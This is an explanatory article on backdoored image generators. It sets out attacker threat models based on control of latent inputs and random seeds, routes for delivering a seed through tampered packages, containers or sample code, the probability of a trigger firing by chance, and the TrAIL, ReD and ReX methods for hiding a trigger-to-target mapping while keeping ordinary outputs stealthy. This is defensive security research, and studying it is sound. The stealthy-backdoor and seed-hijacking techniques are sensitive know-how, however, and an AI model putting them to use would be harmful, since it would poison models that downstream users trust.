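# How much control over latent inputs or random seeds an attacker needs to cause damage with a backdoored generator

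## What are a generator's latent input and random seed, and what is a backdoor?

A generator is a trained model that turns random numbers, sometimes together with a label or a written prompt, into an image, a sound or some other output. A backdoored generator is one that an attacker has altered to give ordinary outputs for almost all random numbers and an output of the attacker's choosing for a few special ones. The person who runs the model usually draws the numbers with standard software and never looks at them. So after planting the backdoor, the attacker still needs the special numbers to reach the model, often on somebody else's computer. The harm they can do depends largely on how much control they have over this.

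Backdoors are better known in classifiers, the models that sort inputs into categories. An attacker can often give a classifier the trigger directly, for instance by adding a small mark to a photograph that the classifier will process. With a generator, a program creates the random input when it is needed, and the attacker's options depend on how the program does so.

### From seed to image

Computers mostly get their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that starts from one number, the random seed, and computes a long sequence that looks random. A toy version with eight-bit numbers is enough to follow one output from beginning to end. Let each number come from the one before it by the rule

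next = (141 × previous + 3) mod 256

where "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256. A seed of 7 gives 990, which leaves a remainder of 222, or 11011110 in bits. Putting 222 through the same rule gives 73, or 01001001.

Most generators need numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dividing 222 and 73 by 256 gives the fractions 0.867 and 0.285. One way to convert each fraction is to find the value that has that share of the area under the bell curve to its left. About 86.7% of the area lies to the left of 1.11 and about 28.5% to the left of −0.57, which gives the vector z = (1.11, −0.57), called the latent input. The distribution from which an ordinary user draws the latent input, here the standard normal, is called the sampling distribution and written P_sample.

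Suppose that a generator G makes pictures of four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 255 for white, and that training has produced a simple formula. The upper two pixels are 128 + 60z₁ and 128 − 60z₁, and the lower two are 128 + 60z₂ and 128 − 60z₂. For the z above, G(z) is a picture with 195 and 61 in the top row and 94 and 162 in the bottom row. A seed of 8 gives z = (−0.21, 1.60) and a quite different picture, but a seed of 7 always gives the first picture. Anyone who knows the seed, the rule and the model can work out the picture in advance.

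Real generators work the same way but take more numbers as input. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) set out the first formal threat model for backdoored generators. It used latent inputs with 100 coordinates in its experiments on small images and 512 in its attack on StyleGAN, a large model that generates photorealistic human faces.

Many users never choose a seed. Hugging Face's Diffusers software uses a different seed on each run unless the user sets one, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility*. A user who wants repeatable images passes in an object that holds the state of the pseudorandom number generator. Each draw changes that state, so a second image from the same object differs from the first. Diffusers runs on the PyTorch library, whose own page, *Reproducibility* (2026), explains that the same seed gives the same series of numbers in the same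 environment. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor (GPU). Predicting an output from a seed therefore also requires knowing the software, the hardware and how many numbers the program has already drawn.

### How the main kinds of generator use these numbers

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator err more often. After training, only the generator is needed to make images. The user draws the latent input z once, and a single pass through the generator produces G(z). The generator in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) receives noise only at its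 first layer, so z determines the whole output.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a similar arrangement. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes it as two coupled models. An encoder maps a training image to a distribution over latent vectors z, and a decoder maps a latent vector to a distribution over images. Users often take the mean of that distribution as the image. *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review of the field, explains that z has a fixed standard normal prior during training. To generate a new image, the user draws z from that prior and runs only the decoder, so the decoder is the generator for the purposes of a backdoor.

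Diffusion models work in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added varying amounts of normal noise to training images and trained a network to predict the noise. Generation runs in the opposite direction. It begins with pure noise, written x_T, and takes away a little of the predicted noise at a time until an image, x₀, remains. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. The starting noise x_T is the latent input here, and it is much larger than a typical GAN's z because it has as many numbers as the image: 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. (Stable Diffusion and similar text-to-image models run the process on a compressed version of the image, which brings the count down.)

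How far the starting noise fixes the image depends on the sampling rule. In the original method, called DDPM after the title of the paper, every step except the last also adds fresh random noise, so two runs from the same x_T can end in different images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a family of rules that includes DDPM as one member:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · εₜ

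Here x̂₀ is the network's current estimate of the finished image, ε̂ is its estimate of the noise in xₜ, and εₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. The α values follow a fixed schedule that shifts weight from noise to image over the steps, and σₜ sets how much fresh noise is added. One choice of σₜ gives DDPM. Setting σₜ to zero at every step removes the last term and gives DDIM, in which the starting noise and any prompt fully determine the image.

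Both methods use the same trained network, so whoever runs the model can switch between them without retraining. The switch matters to an attacker who can set only x_T, because that attacker cannot control the later random draws in DDPM. Setting the seed fixes those draws too, so the switch matters less to an attacker who can do that. Song and colleagues also found that DDIM runs of different lengths from the same x_T give images with similar high-level features, so changing the number of steps does not remove x_T's influence.

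The seed strongly influences a generator's output even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes an experiment that generated about 46 million images from 1,024 seeds, more than 22,000 prompts and two text-to-image models. A classifier trained on the images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 could identify the seed behind a new image 99.99% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale images whatever the prompt. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that changing only the seed can greatly alter an image's composition, quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

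The 2024 study also tested changing the seed partway through generation, which had no visible effect. But the test used DDIM sampling, which in its standard form adds no noise after the start, so the result is probably weak evidence of how much the later noise draws matter under DDPM.

### What makes a generator backdoored

Rawat and colleagues define the backdoor by two aims. Write P_data for the distribution of outputs that the generator ought to produce, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The attacker chooses a distribution over latent inputs, P_trigger, and a distribution over outputs, P_target. Either can be a single point. The tampered generator G* should then meet these conditions:

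- **Fidelity:** when Z* comes from P_trigger, G*(Z*) follows P_target.
- **Stealth:** when Z comes from P_sample, G*(Z) follows P_data.

In several of their experiments, the ordinary outputs were handwritten digits and the target was an icon of a devil's face. With the four-pixel generator, an attacker might pick z* = (1.50, 0.25) as the trigger and an all-black square as the target. The clean generator cannot make that square, because the upper two pixels of its output always add up to 256. The backdoored generator makes it at z* and still makes the usual pictures for seeds 7 and 8.

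Some consequences follow from the definition alone. A generator of this kind gives one output for each latent input, so an attacker who wants a hundred different targets needs at least a hundred triggers. And if the targets lie wholly outside P_data, perfect stealth requires that an ordinary draw has zero probability of landing on a trigger. That is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Under a continuous distribution such as the normal, every single point has probability zero, including points in the middle of the range where users' draws commonly fall. (Real trained networks only approximate the two aims, and outputs close to the trigger can go wrong too.)

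Stealth here concerns only the outputs a user would get in normal operation, so an engineer who inspects the model may still find the backdoor. For example, an attacker could add a second generator to the model, with a switch that turns it on for the trigger. Rawat and colleagues point out that this design achieves both aims perfectly, but that anyone who inspects the model's structure can easily spot it.

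An attacker's target output can look ordinary. For example, a company might use a generator to produce anonymised records, or data with a bias removed. The attacker's targets could be records that contain real personal information, or data slanted against a disadvantaged group. Such outputs can overlap with the legitimate ones, and a person skimming a batch might well see nothing wrong.

### Why victims run other people's models

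All this assumes that the victim runs a generator that someone else trained or had the chance to alter. Rawat and colleagues argue that such victims will be common, because training takes large amounts of data, specialist skill and computing power. Training StyleGAN, their example, took up to 40 GPU-days, the equivalent of one GPU running for 40 days. Companies without those resources can download a ready-made model from a public collection, or "model zoo". An attacker can train a compromised generator from scratch or modify a clean one, then upload it under an open-source licence. Modifying a generator takes far less computing than training one. The IBM researchers needed less than one day on one GPU to hide a picture of a stop sign in StyleGAN.

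Plenty of firms in 2026 could afford forty GPU-days. The cost argument is stronger for large text-to-image models, whose training, according to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, takes so much computing power that only a few well-equipped labs can do this kind of research. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, point out that developers publish pre-trained diffusion models widely on open platforms such as Hugging Face, which makes it easier for attackers to spread manipulated ones. These points suggest that attackers could get backdoored models to users, but they don't show how often anyone has done so. Rawat and colleagues built the backdoored models they studied.

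### What counts as damage

The most obvious harm is that the victim publishes or sells a harmful output. Rawat and colleagues imagine a generator of dinosaur cartoons that produces offensive images, and a generator of nursery rhymes that produces hate speech.

A less visible harm arises when nobody looks at each output. Companies use generators to enlarge the training sets of other models, a practice called data augmentation. If target outputs get into such a set, they contaminate the downstream model, which is the model the victim trains on the generator's outputs. The victim may already have supplied that model to customers.

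A backdoored generator can also cause losses without producing a single target output. Rawat and colleagues expect that a chief compliance officer who learned what the generator could produce would shut it down at once, especially if the targets were offensive or illegal, and would order checks on everything made with it. In the worst case, the company would have to assert that no target output had appeared during data augmentation. If it could not, it might have to scrap every application built with the generator and notify its customers, and it could then face contract penalties and a damaged reputation. This is a prediction, and a company that had kept all its generated data could at least search it. But the prediction is plausible for a business with cautious customers, and if it is right, an attacker could do harm just by letting the victim find out about the backdoor.

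The other harms require a trigger to reach the model. Once the victim has deployed the model, the attacker's influence over z can range from full control, to control of some of its coordinates, to control or knowledge of the random seed, to no control and only the knowledge that the victim is using the model.

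## What does each level of control allow, and how is it measured?

Those four levels come from a single sentence in Rawat and colleagues' threat model, which treats "control over or knowledge of" the random seed as one level, although control and knowledge have very different results. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), a study of attacks on randomness in machine learning, separates predicting a seed from manipulating it. An attacker can predict a seed when the software has a weakness, such as a constant seed or one taken from the system clock. Manipulating it may require a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a library or other component the victim's software relies on.

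Their study is mostly about training models, but the distinction applies equally to running a generator. Someone who sets the seed decides which latent inputs the generator receives, while someone who only knows the seed can work out those inputs in advance, as in the example with seed 7, but cannot change them.

### Who could hold each kind of control

Full control is easiest to imagine when the attacker runs the generator. In *BAAAN* (2020), an early attack on GANs, Salem, Sautter and colleagues assumed that the adversary makes the noise vectors, adds the trigger and queries the model with them. Later work has kept this assumption. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), the models generate networks of nodes and links, and the attacker controls the noise that starts the sampling.

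*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks that depend on a diffusion model's starting noise have little practical value, because an attacker cannot access that noise when the model runs on a victim's machine. It considers a threat realistic only if the backdoor can activate "by natural means at a controllable rate".

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes some ways an attacker can gain control of the latent input or seed. The victim might install a malicious Python package, download a tampered container image (a ready-made software environment), or run a script from a model repository. Any of these can replace the function that draws normally distributed random numbers. The replacement can return the same latent input every time, or start the pseudorandom number generator from a seed the attacker chooses.

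I don't think these two papers conflict much, although the second sounds like a rebuttal of the first.

Aiken and colleagues assume an attacker who only uploads a model, whereas You and colleagues assume one who can run code on the victim's computer. An attacker who can run code there may not need a backdoored generator, and You and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged.

Rawat and colleagues also suggest an easier way to get a known seed: the attacker could publish sample code alongside the model, with a line that sets the random number generator to a chosen state. StyleGAN's own sample code has such a line, so a victim would have little reason to find it odd.

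It is harder to say who would control only some coordinates. It could be a customer of an online service that lets users set a few latent coordinates and draws the rest at random.

An attacker can also learn a seed after the image has been generated. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) presents a method that recovers the seed by comparing the image's compressed form with the noise that each candidate seed would produce. By then the attacker has usually trained and released the model, so the trigger is fixed. Knowing the seed before training is much more useful, because the attacker can then make the victim's future latent input the trigger.

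| Level | What the attacker chooses | Who might hold this power | Which triggers suffice | What harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of z | Every coordinate | Someone who queries the generator, an insider, the author of a malicious package | Any | Targets on demand |
| Control of some coordinates | Those coordinates, while the rest stay random | A customer of a service with adjustable latent settings | Triggers that depend only on those coordinates, or partly on luck | Targets on demand or with some probability |
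| Power to set the seed | One number, which fixes every draw | The author of sample code, a package or a container image | Triggers that some available seed produces | Targets at a predictable point in the run |
| Knowledge of the seed before training | The trigger, but not the draw | Someone who has seen the victim's scripts or expects a fixed default | A trigger placed on a draw that the victim will make | At least one target, if the prediction is right |
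| Knowledge of the seed after training | Nothing | Someone who recovers the seed from published images | Only triggers that the victim's draws already hit | A forecast of any targets, but no means of causing them |
| No control | Nothing | Anyone whose model the victim uses | Trigger sets that ordinary draws sometimes hit | Occasional targets, and the harm that comes from discovery |

### Measuring fidelity, stealth and chance activation

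When the target is a single image, Rawat and colleagues measure fidelity by the squared distance between that image and the generator's output on the trigger. One of their attacks on a generator of handwritten digits reduced this distance to 0.008, which is very close to a perfect copy.

Stealth is measured in two ways. If the attacker started from a clean generator, the first measure is the average squared distance between the outputs of the clean and backdoored versions on the same ordinary latent inputs. The second is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images as a separate image-recognition network represents them. Lower FID is better, and the clean digit generator scored 7.68 while the backdoored one scored 7.04, so by this measure the backdoor did not reduce image quality.

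Both measures of stealth are poor at detecting rare events. Suppose one ordinary output in a million were the devil's face, at a squared distance of 2,000 from the digit that should have appeared. This would add only 0.002 to the average distance, which was already 0.11 in the attack just described. A victim who generated millions of images would still get several that showed the devil's face.

The activation probability q, the chance that one ordinary draw produces the target, captures this risk directly. Each draw misses with probability 1 − q, so N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one target is therefore

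1 − (1 − q)^N

If each draw has probability q of triggering the backdoor, the chance that at least one of N draws triggers it is roughly Nq when Nq is small, and about 63% when N equals 1/q. This assumes the draws are independent. A victim who restarts the program a thousand times with the same seed gets the same latent inputs each time, so the repeats add nothing to N.

The right value of N depends on whom the attacker wants to harm. For a particular company, N might be the 100,000 images in one training set. An attacker who doesn't care who is harmed can count every image anyone makes with the model. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, cite a figure of more than 22 billion assets generated with Adobe's Firefly by April 2025. If q were one in a billion, that many images would include about 22 targets, while the company's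 100,000 images would have only about one chance in 10,000 of including any.

### Perfect stealth rules out extra damage by chance

Rawat and colleagues' Proposition 1 formalizes the two limits drawn earlier from the definition of a backdoor. First, there must be at least as many triggers as targets. Second, if the targets lie entirely outside the ordinary data, perfect stealth requires a trigger set with probability zero under P_sample.

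Let T be the set of targets. Every ordinary draw that lands on a trigger gives an output in T, so the probability of landing on a trigger is at most the probability that an ordinary output is in T. Under perfect stealth, ordinary outputs follow P_data exactly, so this upper bound equals P_data(T). The bound also holds for targets that overlap with ordinary data. If the targets never occur in ordinary data, P_data(T) is zero, and so is the chance of landing on a trigger.

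Now suppose the target is a slanted record, and one in 200 ordinary records is already slanted. Under perfect stealth, ordinary draws can then hit the trigger up to once in 200 times, but the backdoored generator still produces slanted records no more often than a clean one would. A perfectly stealthy backdoor therefore adds no harmful outputs for a victim whose latent inputs the attacker cannot influence, though the victim can still suffer if the backdoor is discovered.

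Real backdoors are not perfectly stealthy, but the same reasoning limits how often they can produce targets by chance. Let δ be the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between a set's probability under the backdoored generator in ordinary use and its probability under P_data. Then targets can appear in ordinary use at a rate of at most P_data(T) + δ. An attacker who wants more damage by chance needs a larger δ, which increases the risk of detection. Aiken and colleagues accept that risk, and their main models produced the target in 2.7% to 28.5% of ordinary draws for the class of image under attack.

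An attacker who wants ordinary sampling to have zero probability of producing a trigger can use a single point or certain infinite sets of points. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues used triggers whose first 50 coordinates were all exactly 0 and whose other 50 came from a normal distribution. There are infinitely many such vectors, but a draw from a continuous normal distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

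On a computer, the chance of drawing one chosen vector can be above zero, because there are only finitely many numbers to draw. You et al. consider a Stable Diffusion latent input with 16,384 coordinates, drawn with a quantum random number device, and put the chance of matching a chosen vector at no more than 2^−1,048,576. They count the vectors that the computer can represent, but this doesn't give an upper limit because some vectors are likelier than others, though the true chance would still be extremely small.

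With an ordinary pseudorandom number generator it can be far larger. If a program picks its seed evenly from 2^32 possibilities, it can produce at most 2^32 different first latent inputs, and each of those has a probability of at least 2^−32, or about one in 4 billion. (Actual seed ranges vary with the software.)

### Why some ordinary draws near a trigger go wrong

Proposition 2 concerns triggers that lie where ordinary draws can fall. Suppose every target is at least some distance ε from all the ordinary data, and the generator is continuous, so a small enough change in z makes only a small change in the output. Then an ordinary draw has a positive probability of giving an output outside the ordinary data. Rawat and colleagues call this the detection probability.

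In the four-pixel generator from earlier, the backdoor's target is an all-black square at z* = (1.50, 0.25). Each row of a clean picture adds up to 256, so the black square is at a distance of 256 from the nearest clean picture. If the backdoored generator is continuous, latent inputs very close to z* must give nearly black squares, which the clean generator cannot produce either. These inputs fill a small disc around z*, and a latent input drawn from a normal distribution has some chance of landing in it.

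The probability that an ordinary draw lands in the trigger region depends heavily on the number of coordinates. With two coordinates, about one ordinary draw in 64,000 lands in the disc if its radius is 0.01. With 100 coordinates and a trigger drawn from the normal distribution, even a ball of radius 1 around the trigger typically has a probability of around 10^−101. Proposition 2 guarantees only that the probability is above zero.

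Rawat and colleagues give an example with a much larger region. Suppose the trigger's coordinates are all positive and the generator gives abnormal outputs for every z with all-positive coordinates. Each coordinate of an ordinary draw is positive half the time, so the detection probability is 2^−d for d coordinates. They take d = 128, a common choice, which gives about 3 × 10^−39. Even 22 billion draws would have less than one chance in 10^28 of finding an abnormal output.

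An output can be abnormal without being recognisable as the target. The four-pixel generator might produce something between black and an ordinary picture, such as four pixels at 100. No clean generator could make this plain grey square, but nobody would mistake it for the attacker's black one. If the target is an offensive picture, a half-formed version may be only a smear. The detection probability counts every such failure, while q should count only outputs close enough to the target to cause the damage the attacker intends, so any measurement of q needs a stated tolerance.

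Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a theorem that connects the two quantities. They were studying ordinary GANs and VAEs, but the result holds for any generator that turns standard normal inputs into outputs without stretching distances by more than some factor L, called its Lipschitz constant. If an ordinary draw gives a target with probability q, then the share of outputs within a distance r of a target, counting the targets themselves, is at least

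Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/L)

Here Φ(x) is the share of the area under the bell curve to the left of x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If q is one in a trillion, Φ⁻¹(q) is about −7.03. When r equals L, targets and near-targets together are then at least 800 times as common as targets alone. If the generator can stretch distances ten times as much, that minimum falls to about 2 times. All these outputs are abnormal as long as r is smaller than the gap between the targets and the ordinary data.

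This is why, as Rawat and colleagues note, an attacker will generally try to make the generator change very steeply around the trigger. The attacker could also put the trigger far from the origin, where ordinary draws almost never fall, but this may leave unusual weights in the first layers that a defender could find. A third option is to make the generator discontinuous. The design with a second generator behind a switch is discontinuous, so Proposition 2 does not apply to it.

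A defender cannot treat every abnormal output as a sign of tampering, because clean generators also produce them, for much the same reason. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) points out that a continuous function cannot map a connected space, such as the space of latent inputs, to a disconnected one. If the real data fall into separate groups, such as pictures of different digits, the generator must sometimes produce something in between.

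*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that limits the share of a generator's outputs that can fall within the real data when the data form two equally common groups. If the distance between the groups equals the generator's Lipschitz constant, the limit is about 64%. Generators with a larger Lipschitz constant can exceed this.

Clean diffusion models can also produce abnormal outputs. Bhosale and colleagues derived a lower limit on the probability density that a diffusion model gives to points away from the real data. The limit shrinks with distance from the data but never reaches zero, and they connect it with familiar errors such as hands with extra fingers. So a detection probability above zero does not distinguish a backdoored generator from a clean one. A defender would have to show that the abnormal outputs are more frequent than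 usual, or that they resemble something an attacker would want.

### One trigger at every level

This example is invented, and its figures are calculated, not taken from the papers. Suppose a generator takes latent inputs with 100 coordinates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it produces the backdoor's target only when 40 particular coordinates have a certain pattern of plus and minus signs, whatever their sizes, and that it always does so then. In a random input, each sign is right half the time, so the probability q of producing the target is 2^−40, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

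| What the attacker can do | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^−40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion for each image |
| Set 20 of the 40 coordinates | 2^−20 | About 1 in a million for each image |
| Search 2^32 seeds after training, then set one | 2^32 × 2^−40 | About 1 in 256 that any seed works for the first image |
| Know the seed before training | Choose the pattern to fit the draw | Certain, if the prediction is right |
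| Set all 100 coordinates | Use the right signs | Certain |

An attacker with no control over the latent inputs or seeds needs an enormous number of images. A million images would give about a one-in-a-million chance of success, and 22 billion would give only a 2% chance.

Controlling 20 of the 40 coordinates that matter makes each image about a million times more likely to produce the target. If the attacker controls them for a million images, the chance of producing at least one target is about 61%. Twenty coordinates picked at random from all 100 would include, on average, only eight of those 40. Setting those eight correctly would leave 32 signs to chance, so each image would have about a one in 4 billion chance of producing the target.

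Searching the same seeds again gives the same results, so an attacker who finds no good seed the first time gains nothing by repeating the search. If the search succeeds, the attacker can use that seed as often as they like. They can improve the odds by checking later images in each run as well as the first. If the victim makes 256 images per run, 2^32 seeds lead to 2^40 latent inputs, and the chance that at least one fits the pattern rises to about 63%.

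Control over some of the coordinates can be enough if the attacker can also choose the seed. An attacker who sets 20 of the coordinates needs a seed that gives the other 20 the right signs, and about 4,096 of the 2^32 seeds should do so.

The four levels leave out some forms of influence. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that changed one bit in every 64 inside a pseudorandom number generator, which still passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute. The attack was meant to undermine a method for certifying the safety of other models, but an attacker could try to bias a generator's latent inputs in a similar way, without choosing any coordinate or seed. If each of the 40 signs came out right 60% of the time instead of 50%, the chance for each image would rise from one in 1.1 trillion to about one in 750 million.

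### Why the levels are not a strict ranking

Full control of every random number that the generator uses is the most an attacker can have over its randomness, and no control is the least. The levels in between do not form a sequence in which each allows everything the previous one does and more.

In the example, an attacker who only knows the seed before training does better than one who can set 20 coordinates of every latent input. The first attacker cannot change any numbers on the victim's computer, but can choose a trigger that the victim will draw anyway.

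Control of a single coordinate can also be more useful to an attacker than control of the seed. Salem and colleagues' trigger was a value of −100 in the last coordinate of the noise vector. Anyone who can set that coordinate can use the trigger, but setting the seed doesn't help because no seed will produce such a value. The Box-Muller transform, a common method that Prabhu and colleagues describe, computes each normal number from a fraction u between 0 and 1, and the result cannot exceed √(−2 ln u) in absolute value. The smallest 64-bit fraction above zero is 2^−64, which gives a maximum of about 9.4.

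Control of one coordinate of the latent input can be enough when the trigger depends on that coordinate alone, as Salem and colleagues' trigger does. Rawat and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they write that an attacker needs full control if the triggers lie entirely outside the range of ordinary draws.

In diffusion models, an attacker with "full control of the latent input" still doesn't control the fresh noise that DDPM adds at later steps. You and colleagues therefore built a version of their attack that sets the seed, in addition to the one that fixes the starting noise.

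When an attacker learns the seed can matter as much as the kind of control they have. Suppose a company always generates its images with seed 7, and the attacker knows its software and settings. If the attacker learns the seed before training, they can compute the company's first latent input and build the backdoor around it. If they learn it after releasing the model, they can still compute that input, but it has only a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of matching the 40-sign trigger. Their best hope is then to persuade the company to install an updated model with a trigger made for seed 7.

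## How is a harmful output tied to a chosen latent input?

An attacker can use any latent input as the trigger, but it is hard to make that input produce the target without changing the generator's other outputs. Rawat and colleagues considered two obvious methods before developing three of their own. With data poisoning, the attacker can't choose which latent input becomes the trigger. A hard-coded branch allows that choice but leaves the backdoor easy to see.

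### Poisoning the training data

In data poisoning, the attacker adds copies of the target to the training set and lets training run as usual. If the set holds n ordinary images and p copies of the target, a well-trained generator should produce the target in p/(p + n) of its outputs. Rawat and colleagues needed a share of at least 10% before the generator reproduced the target reasonably well. At that level, the backdoor was no longer stealthy and training had become unstable.

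To make the target 10% of the set, an attacker would have to add about 7,800 pictures of it to 70,000 handwritten digits. If the generator then produced the target in a tenth of its outputs, a victim who looked at 50 outputs would have a more than 99% chance of seeing it.

Poisoning the training images, however many, also cannot tie the target to a latent input chosen in advance, because the training set contains no latent inputs. A GAN's training program draws fresh values of z at every step and never pairs them with particular training images. The attacker can still search the finished model for values of z that happen to produce the target.

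Later data poisoning attacks are subtler but still don't involve choosing a latent input. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) changed how often two features occur together in a training set while keeping each feature as common as before. In one case they replaced 70,170 of 121,599 celebrity photographs so that high cheekbones and the label "male" coincided more often. A GAN trained on the altered set produced faces in which the two features were significantly more closely linked. The overview *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes Silent Branding, an attack that puts repeated branding into the training images and needs no trigger. Both attacks affect ordinary outputs, so they suit an attacker who expects to have no control later. Mohus and colleagues note that backdoors in generators, by contrast, have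 required control over the training process.

### A hard-coded branch

The second obvious method is the switch mentioned earlier. The attacker trains a separate generator, G_target, to produce the targets, and joins it to a clean generator G:

G*(z) = G_target(z) if z is a trigger, and G(z) otherwise

For this method, the attacker needs a copy of a clean generator but none of its training data. Nobody can find the backdoor from ordinary outputs alone, but Rawat and colleagues call the method naive because they expect anyone who inspects the model's structure to spot the backdoor.

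Inspectors may overlook a malicious addition to the network. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added malicious branch. Such a branch can look less odd than a second generator would. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that an attacker can build one from common components, and that it keeps working after the victim retrains the network from scratch on a completely new dataset.

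In one experiment that Childress and colleagues describe, a backdoor of this kind still worked 96.2% of the time after the model's owner reset and retrained all the weights, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights.

Those findings concern classifiers and only partly apply to the two-generator design. Resetting the weights would erase the picture stored in G_target, but the switch would remain. Ordinary further training would probably change G_target little, because ordinary latent samples never reach it.

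Automatic scanners have already flagged such branches in public models, including one called SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues consider these cases suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the dormant branches.

### A loss with two terms

The attacks that Rawat and colleagues developed hide the backdoor in the ordinary weights. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to make some number, the loss, as small as possible. Their loss has one term for each of the attacker's two aims:

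L = L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity

For a single trigger z* and a single target x*, the fidelity term is the squared distance already used to measure fidelity:

L_fidelity = ‖G*(z*) − x*‖²

With more triggers, the attacker averages this distance over all of them and can assign each a different target. The stealth term measures how far the generator's behavior on ordinary latent inputs departs from normal, and the three methods differ partly in how they calculate it. The positive number λ sets the weight of fidelity relative to stealth.

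The four-pixel generator shows how the two terms conflict. At the trigger z* = (1.50, 0.25), the clean version produces pixels of 218, 38, 143 and 113. Their squared distance from the all-black target is 82,186, so the clean generator has a large fidelity loss, though its stealth loss is zero. A generator that made a black square from every z would have a fidelity loss of zero but a stealth loss of 79,936, if stealth loss is the average squared distance from the clean pictures.

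Suppose the attacker can change only the constant in each pixel's formula and the multipliers of z₁ and z₂. With λ = 1, minimizing the total loss gives pixels of 51, 9, 33 and 26 at the trigger, which is dark but not black. Pixels in ordinary pictures are typically off by about 60 grey levels. Raising λ to 100 makes the trigger's picture almost perfectly black, but the typical error in ordinary pictures rises to nearly 80. No value of λ gives a good backdoor here, because a formula this simple cannot change its output near one z without changing it everywhere else. A network with millions of weights has far more freedom to make such a local change.

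*Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks* (Ong, Chan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of loss for a legitimate purpose, letting owners prove that a generator is theirs. The method fixes some coordinates of z at a constant value and trains a GAN to add a logo to its output whenever it receives such an input. The loss is the generator's usual one plus λ times a measure of how far the marked picture is from the intended one. An owner who suspects theft can query the model with such an input and look for the logo. Mathematically this is a backdoor, but it differs from an attack in who plants it and what the output contains.

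### Three ways of training the generator

**TrAIL** (training with adversarial loss) builds the generator from scratch. Its stealth term is the loss a developer would use to train a clean model, such as a GAN loss based on how well the generator makes the discriminator err. The attacker trains the generator as usual, but also trains it to output x* when given z*. This works for both VAEs and GANs, but the attacker needs the full training data and the skill to train a generator.

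**ReD** (retraining with distillation) starts from a clean generator that somebody else has trained. The attacker makes a copy and adjusts its weights, using the average squared distance from the original's outputs as the stealth term:

L_stealth = average of ‖G*(z) − G(z)‖² over z from P_sample

The attacker can draw as many values of z as they like and use the clean generator to produce the correct output for each. They therefore mainly need a copy of the generator, such as a downloaded one, and don't need the original data or training program.

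**ReX** (retraining with expansion) uses the same loss as ReD but leaves every original weight unchanged. The attacker adds new units beside the existing ones in several consecutive layers and trains only the new units. The old and new units don't exchange signals until the last expanded layer, which adds their contributions together. If the new units contribute nothing, the output is exactly the clean generator's. In the four-pixel case, they would have to contribute almost nothing at ordinary values of z, and −218, −38, −143 and −113 at the trigger.

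ReX makes the model larger. Its new weight matrices also contain blocks of zeros where the old and new units don't connect, which an inspector may notice. ReD and TrAIL can keep a standard architecture.

### Results on small images

Rawat and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) tested the methods on three small generators, each of which took latent inputs with 100 coordinates. Two were DCGANs, a 2016 GAN design for images. One DCGAN made handwritten digits like those in MNIST, and the other made small colour pictures like those in CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. The third generator was the decoder of a VAE trained on MNIST.

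The researchers chose the devil's face as the target because it looks nothing like the training images, so a clean generator could not easily produce it. They drew five triggers at random from the sampling distribution, ran a separate attack with each, and averaged the results. For the main comparison they set λ to 1. They had tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 on the DCGANs, and any value between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack.

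The table shows the distance between the target and the output on the trigger, two measures of the quality of ordinary outputs (FID and inception score), and the average squared change in ordinary outputs. Lower FID is better. The inception score, for which higher is better, uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable each output is and how varied the outputs are as a group. The last column does not apply to TrAIL, which has no clean original.

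| Generator | Version | Distance from target | FID | Inception score | Change in ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, MNIST | Clean | – | 7.676 | 2.524 | 0 |
| | TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.878 | 2.412 | – |
| | ReD | 0.008 | 7.040 | 2.507 | 0.110 |
| | ReX | 0.407 | 6.984 | 2.492 | 0.005 |
| VAE, MNIST | Clean | – | 35.773 | 2.621 | 0 |
| | TrAIL | 1.996 | 36.377 | 2.625 | – |
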